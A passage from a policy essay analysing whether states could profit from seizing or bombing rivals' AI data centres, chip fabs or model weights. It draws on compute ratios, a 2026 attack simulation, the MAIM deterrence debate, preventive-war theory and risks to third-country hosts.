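Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is a better precedent. It took about three weeks and met almost no armed resistance, but Russia already had a naval base and thousands of troops on the peninsula. Russia gained control of Chornomornaftogaz, a Ukrainian state company that produced gas in the Black Sea, along with its drilling rigs. The gas kept flowing, so the usable share was high. But the seizure led to a much longer war, and in 2023 an international tribunal ordered Russia to pay Ukraine's state gas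 company $5 billion for what it had taken in Crimea.

### Whether a short lead could justify a long war

If AI progress became very fast, a model a few months ahead of its rivals might be worth more than anything a conqueror has captured. One could then argue that seizing it would justify even a long war.

Faster progress makes a lead more valuable but also shortens it. Suppose a captured model is a year ahead at today's pace, and it takes three months to capture it and get it running. The captor has nine months of advantage left. If everyone's progress were three times as fast, the lead would last only four months, and the captor would have one month left. To do equally well, the captor would need that month to be worth nine times as much as a month at today's pace. If progress were four times as fast, the lead would end on the day the model started running, and the captor would have no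 advantage left, however valuable each month of lead was.

To cover what China might lose in the first year of a war over Taiwan, a captured model would have to make all of China's AI computing about 38 times as valuable for a full year. If the lead lasted only a month, the computing would have to be nearly 450 times as valuable during that month.

This could change if the attacker captures the model in the first days and the long war comes afterwards. The captor could then use its lead before it faded, perhaps to win the war. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years, and within a month of its first test it had used two bombs and Japan had announced its surrender. But the monopoly did not give it lasting control over the Soviet Union. Some people will read this as evidence that a short lead fades before anyone can turn it into permanent power. Others will say that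 the United States chose not to try, and that a more ruthless government might have.

The war might instead stop the rival's progress by cutting off its chips or destroying its laboratories. A lead that would have lasted four months might then last for years. But most of that gain would come from stopping the rival, whether or not the attacker also captured a model.

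## When taking compute shifts the balance of power

A seizure that loses money could still be attractive if it narrowed a rival's lead in AI for long enough to matter.

### Why captured chips count twice

One way to compare two countries is to divide the attacker's compute by its rival's:

**Attacker's compute relative to its rival's = (A + u × S) / (B − S)**

*A* is the attacker's existing compute, *B* is the rival's, *S* is the amount the attacker takes, and *u* is the share of that amount the attacker can use. Captured chips count twice because they add to the top of the fraction and reduce the bottom. In this example, the attacker starts with 20 units and the rival with 60, of which 10 are at stake.

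| What happens to the 10 units | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 |
| The attacker destroys them | 0.40 |
| The attacker captures them and can use half | 0.50 |
| The attacker captures them and can use all | 0.60 |

If half the chips are usable, the ratio rises by 0.17, of which 0.07 comes from the rival's loss alone. Denying the rival chips contributes more than using them only if the usable share, *u*, is smaller than *A/B*, which is one third here. A fab that has lost its foreign suppliers would be far below that level, so nearly all the benefit of capturing it would come from denial. A data centre that the captor could restart at 40% of its former output would be slightly above it, so use would contribute slightly more than denial.

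Denial is also much easier than capture, because missiles can destroy a site that an army would have to reach, hold and repair. Destroying 20 units raises the ratio to 0.50, the same as capturing 10 and using half of them, so an attacker that can destroy twice as much as it can capture does not need to send troops. If it does send them and the defenders destroy the chips first, the ratio still reaches 0.40.

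The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, a Chinese-to-American ratio of 0.14. If China destroyed a tenth of the American total, the ratio would rise to 0.15. If it somehow captured that tenth and could use 40% of it, the ratio would rise to 0.20. To reach half the American level by destruction alone, China would have to destroy 72% of the compute in the United States.

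The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If leads grow with the logarithm of the ratio, moving from 0.33 to 0.50 would cut the rival's lead by two to four months, and destroying the 10 units would cut it by one or two. This conversion is rough, and a lead in AI is not the same as power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost.

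### How quickly new chips replace the losses

If a country's total compute grows as fast as sales of AI chips, about 2.5 times a year, a rival with 60 units would replace a loss of 10 in about two months. If both countries' compute grows that fast and the attacker raises its ratio to 0.50 by capturing chips, the ratio would fall to 0.39 after one year and 0.36 after two.

Stopping the production of new chips has a more lasting effect. The next table shows how far behind schedule each of three attacks would put a country if its compute would otherwise have grown by a factor of 2.5 each year and nobody rebuilt the lost factories.

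| Time since the attack | 90% of chips destroyed | 90% of new supply stopped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months behind | 10 months behind | 30 months behind |
| Two years | 2 months behind | 18 months behind | 30 months behind |
| Three years | under 1 month behind | 24 months behind | 30 months behind |

A country with 100 units of compute would normally have 250 a year later. If it lost 90 units but kept its suppliers, it would have 160 by then, putting it about six months behind. If it kept its 100 units but lost 90% of its new supply, it would have only 115, and the shortfall would keep growing.

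#### A simulation of attacks on AI

The table leaves out better training methods and the victim's response. A simulation published in July 2026 includes both. It works in four steps:

1. It sets a target for the "effective compute" needed to train an AI of a given ability. Better methods count as extra chips, so a method that halves the computing needed doubles effective compute.
2. It forecasts how much compute the United States and China will have and how they will spread it among sites. It gives China about 14% of the world total, falling to 9% by the time of the attack as Washington partly closes off imports, smuggling and renting.
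3. It estimates how fast methods improve, which depends partly on compute.
4. It removes chips, cuts off the supply of new ones, or both, and measures how much later each country reaches the target.

Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's compute in one attack barely changes the date, because the country adds more compute each year than it did the year before. Destroying the fabs and packaging plants of TSMC and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But an attacker has to do this early, because by the time a rival's models look dangerous, the rival will already have installed most of the chips it needs.

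Attacking chips and factories together doesn't raise the peak delay much, but it keeps the attack effective for longer. The most effective plan is to destroy 90% of the chips at the start and then 90% of new ones every month. The attacker would have to keep bombing the rival's territory for as long as it wanted the delay to last.

The victim can recover much of the lost time by pooling its remaining chips. In the simulation, the government gives 90% of surviving compute to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. If that developer had 20 of a country's 100 units of compute and an attack destroyed half the total, the government could give it 45 of the remaining 50, more than twice what it had before. Pooling nearly offsets the effect of the combined attack on chips and factories, and after a weaker attack it can leave the leading developer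 better off. A blockade of Taiwan intended to slow the American project might therefore speed it up.

No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. Even that would require hitting several dozen sites, at a conservative estimate, and some of them several times.

The result depends on assumptions that could be wrong in either direction:

- The victim keeps building as planned. Private investors might refuse to fund data centres that an enemy was bombing, which would lengthen the delay unless the government paid instead.
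- AI soon speeds up its own development. If it does so only slightly, better methods will make up for less of the lost compute, and the delay will be longer.
- Chips stay concentrated in large sites. If owners spread them out, an attacker will need to hit far more targets.
- The attacker goes only for chips and their supply. Killing researchers or wrecking the electricity grid might cause a longer delay, but would make a wider war more likely.

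I don't put much weight on the exact figure of three years, because nobody has tested forecasts of how fast AI will improve itself. The finding that replacement matters more than the initial loss is more reliable, because it also follows from simple arithmetic.

An attack can also make the victim try harder. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which continued until the 1991 Gulf War. A country that lost its data centres would probably build new ones underground and put them under military control.

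### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will not let a rival become the only state with superintelligence. They expect states to sabotage such a project, first by covert means and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their view, the threat of sabotage should discourage any state from trying to dominate. They think MAIM already describes relations between the great powers and that governments should make it more stable.

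MAIM is a theory of denial. The saboteur needs the rival's project to fail and gains nothing more by bringing the chips home.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the prediction into three claims, with China as the saboteur, and estimates the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
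| China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%, but they are one researcher's judgements. Lowering each by ten points reduces the result to 15%, and raising each by ten points increases it to 39%.

#### Criticisms of MAIM

Critics say that no clear event would trigger an attack, because progress in AI is gradual and the leader could keep taking steps too small to justify a war. Delaney replies that an uncertain threshold can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. A saboteur could also begin with small cyberattacks to show what it objected to.

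In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr draws a more worrying conclusion from the same uncertainty: each side would watch the other obsessively for signs of a breakthrough, and a mistaken report could start a war. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that large data centres are concentrated and fairly easy to damage. But one of Delaney's examples of an attack that would work rather supports Mazarr's point, because it is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across the United States.

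The threat may also become harder to carry out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect in *Against racing to AGI* that better methods will eventually let developers advance without giant data centres. They add that improved security could make covert sabotage impossible, and states would then have to threaten missile strikes or back down.

I think Mazarr's most serious objection is to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Each side in the Cold War could retaliate after absorbing an attack, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, and this incentive to move first is dangerous even if both governments would prefer peace.

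Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, keep up in AI development, and protect their own infrastructure by hiding, spreading out and hardening it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient. Resilience also makes chips harder to capture. But Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM might prefer remote data centres with imperfect security, which a rival could disable without killing many people.

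### When a preventive war could look rational

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash distinguish between fighting to secure the advantages of AGI and fighting to deny them to a rival. A state would need to seize compute or weights only for the first purpose.

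Political scientists have long asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whether or not it wins. Each state can then expect 30 from a war (half of 100, minus 20), so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 30.

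James Fearon showed in 1995 that states may miss such a deal because each has private information about its own strength. AI makes a missed deal more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are unreliable. Both sides could therefore enter a war expecting to win.

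States may also fight because they can't trust each other's promises, even if they agree about who is stronger. Suppose one of the two states will soon have an AI that lets it dictate terms, leaving the other with only 10. The leader would promise its rival 40 to avoid a war, but once it had the AI, nothing would force it to keep its word. If the rival is certain that the leader would break its promise, it will prefer a war worth 30 to a peace worth 10, although both states would have preferred the deal.

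The rival is unlikely to be certain. Let *q* be the chance that the leader gains this power and uses it, and suppose that peace is otherwise worth 50:

**Value of waiting = 50 − 40 × q**

Waiting is worth more than war unless *q* exceeds 50%. The risk of nuclear war raises that threshold much further. If an attack had a 10% chance of leading to a nuclear exchange that made the outcome 500 worse for the attacker, the value of war would fall from 30 to −20. Accepting the leader's terms would then be better than war even if domination were certain, unless the government valued losing its independence at below −20 instead of the 10 assumed in the example.

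Some governments might think that a shift in the balance of power justifies risking nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States took that risk in the Cuban missile crisis. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking the other over AI work that looked harmless, but they think an attack is more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

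In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States lost some power as a result, but much less than some officials had feared. This is only partly reassuring about superintelligence, which might give a state permanent control of the world in a way that a bomb could not.

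According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If so, a country that fell behind in AI would keep its nuclear deterrent, which is its strongest protection, and would have less reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that wrongly feared losing this deterrent could still be quick to attack in a crisis.

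Chinese experts do not currently seem to expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr cites reports that they see AI as a gradual competition in which putting the technology to use matters as much as having the best model. Their view could change, and threats from Washington might contribute to that.

### How a leader might reassure its rivals

If distrust is the problem, the leader could try to make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival.

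One method is to "tie hands", which means arranging to suffer if it breaks the promise. A president who publicly promises to respect China's sovereignty would lose credibility by attacking it. Patell and Guest see two weaknesses in such promises:

- **Power shift:** A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that has just become far stronger than everyone else. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it had the AI, and break it.
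- **Type shift:** A government that means what it says may lose office or change its mind once it has overwhelming power.

They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the harmful act difficult or impossible. For example, the leader might build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Delaney suggests that such an AI would also have to block attempts to build a successor without the same limit. A rival would need a way to check that the limit was real, and the inspection might reveal how the model worked.

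The leader could also hand over chips or a copy of the model now. The rival would keep these whatever the leader did later, so it would need less trust in the leader to accept the deal. But the leader would give up part of its lead, and would have to trust the rival not to use the chips or model to overtake it.

Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very hard if the rival is certain that the leader will become dominant. It is easier if the rival doubts that AI can deliver such power, that the leader will get it first, and that the leader would use it to crush others. If the rival gives each of these a 60% chance, the chance of all three is about 22%, well below the 50% at which war became attractive in the example. A modest promise might be enough to keep the chance below that threshold.

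Public discussion can push the estimate the other way. CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse a crisis in which China is close to AGI, to find out when and how they would try to block it. It also urges the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China succeeds first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* made this sound like a call for war, although the passages it quotes describe missile attacks as the most dangerous option. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, compared talk of such strikes to terrorism and warned that the idea could become official policy. The editorial shows how quickly a think tank's contingency plan can be taken as evidence of hostile intent, though it does not prove what China's leaders believe.

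### Retaliation and escalation

A great power that attacks another's data centres has to expect attacks on its own, and the same loss hurts the side with less compute more. In the example with 20 units against 60, an attacker that destroys 10 units raises the ratio of its compute to its rival's from 0.33 to 0.40. If the rival destroys 3.3 units in return, the ratio falls back to 0.33. If the attacker instead captured the 10 units and could use half of them, the rival would need to destroy 8.3 units to have the same effect.

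China would be in a worse position, because the United States has about seven times as much compute. Each unit of compute China lost would offset the destruction of seven American units. China also has fewer long-range conventional forces. It buys or smuggles many of its chips from American companies, so an attack on the American supply chain would damage China's too. For these reasons, the July 2026 simulation's conclusion that a Chinese first strike is almost infeasible seems right.

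The United States could win an exchange of attacks on data centres, but it has more to lose if such attacks become normal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for Washington to decide in advance how it would respond to attacks on AI infrastructure or theft of model weights, for example with economic sanctions. It describes the lack of such a policy as a significant gap, and recommends a detailed secret plan for officials and a shorter, vaguer public warning.

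#### Nuclear weapons

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worth the risk. In slightly simplified form, the prize must be worth more than

**(I + (1 − π) × D) / π**

where *I* is the cost of making the attack, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them. Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. With a 90% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than about 120. With a 10% chance, it must be worth more than 9,100. China and the United States both have missiles on submarines, so neither could be confident of disarming the other, and a campaign against data centres would not even attempt it.

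The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, where it assumes that waiting is dangerous because the loser could not strike back. That assumption is doubtful for nuclear powers, since a country that had lost the race could still strike back with its missiles unless the winner's AI could disable nearly all of them.

Nuclear powers have fought each other on a small scale without nuclear war, as India and Pakistan did in 1999 and 2025, so a limited attack might not lead to one. But an invasion to seize an AI campus on a nuclear power's soil would not be limited. The troops would have to stay for months to use the campus, and the defender could not be sure they would stop there. Seizure is therefore more dangerous, as well as harder, than denial by a missile strike, which would be over sooner.

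#### Allies

An attack on a rival's data centres could also lead nervous countries to share their compute with the rival. Finland and Sweden stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War but joined after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Suppose the attacker has raised the ratio of its compute to its rival's to 0.50 by capturing 10 units and using half of them. If countries with 25 units then side with the rival, the attacker has 25 units against 75, and the ratio returns to 0.33.

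### Third countries that host compute

An attacker could avoid a nuclear rival's territory by targeting data centres that the rival's companies use in other countries. Some of the 18% of AI compute outside the United States and China is in countries with small armed forces. Iran took this approach when it struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of dozens of further targets run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

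Clancy and Naugle measure a country's AI power partly by its total compute, and its "AI sovereignty" by the proportion it controls independently. They compare relying on foreign data centres to flying an air force from another country's airfields, where access can be lost. Compute abroad therefore adds to a country's power only while the host can protect it and is willing to share it.

The effect on the balance of power depends on who was using the captured chips. In the table, as in the earlier example, the attacker starts with 20 units of compute and the rival with 60. The attacker then seizes 10 units in a third country and can use half of them.

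| Who used the 10 units before | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| The rival's companies | 0.50 |
| A neutral country's own companies | 0.42 |
| The attacker's own companies, as tenants | 0.25 |

The first case is the only one in which captured compute both adds to the attacker's total and reduces its rival's. In the last case, the attacker ends up below the 0.33 it started with because it destroys half of the compute it was already renting. China would run this risk if it tried to seize compute in Malaysia. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes that ByteDance and Alibaba train their models on American chips in third countries. An attack on one host country would probably lead others to expel Chinese companies.

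| | Nuclear rival | Weakly defended host |
|---|---|---|
| Compute within reach | Most of the world's total | A small part of the 18% |
| Difficulty of capture | Requires invading a great power | Lower, but often far from the attacker |
| Direct retaliation | Severe, possibly nuclear | Limited, unless an ally joins in |
| Effect on the rival | Could be large | Small and soon replaced |
| Alternatives to force | Spying, cyberattack, negotiation | Buying, renting, political pressure |

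A weakly defended host looks like the better target mainly because the attacker has less to lose, but the attacker would also gain much less. If a rival had a tenth of its compute in the host country and its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it could replace the loss in under two months, provided it could still get chips and electricity. An attacker might prefer to threaten the host until it stopped renting compute to the rival, which would have the same effect on the rival without destroying anything.

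A host with a weak army may also have strong allies. Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore have agreed to consult Malaysia if anyone attacks it. In October 2025 President Trump signed an order declaring that the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to itself. An attacker can't be sure whether Britain or the United States would fight, but if either did, the attacker would be at war with a nuclear power over a much smaller prize. The safest target would be a country with many AI chips and no protector, but companies have good reason not to build data centres in such a country.
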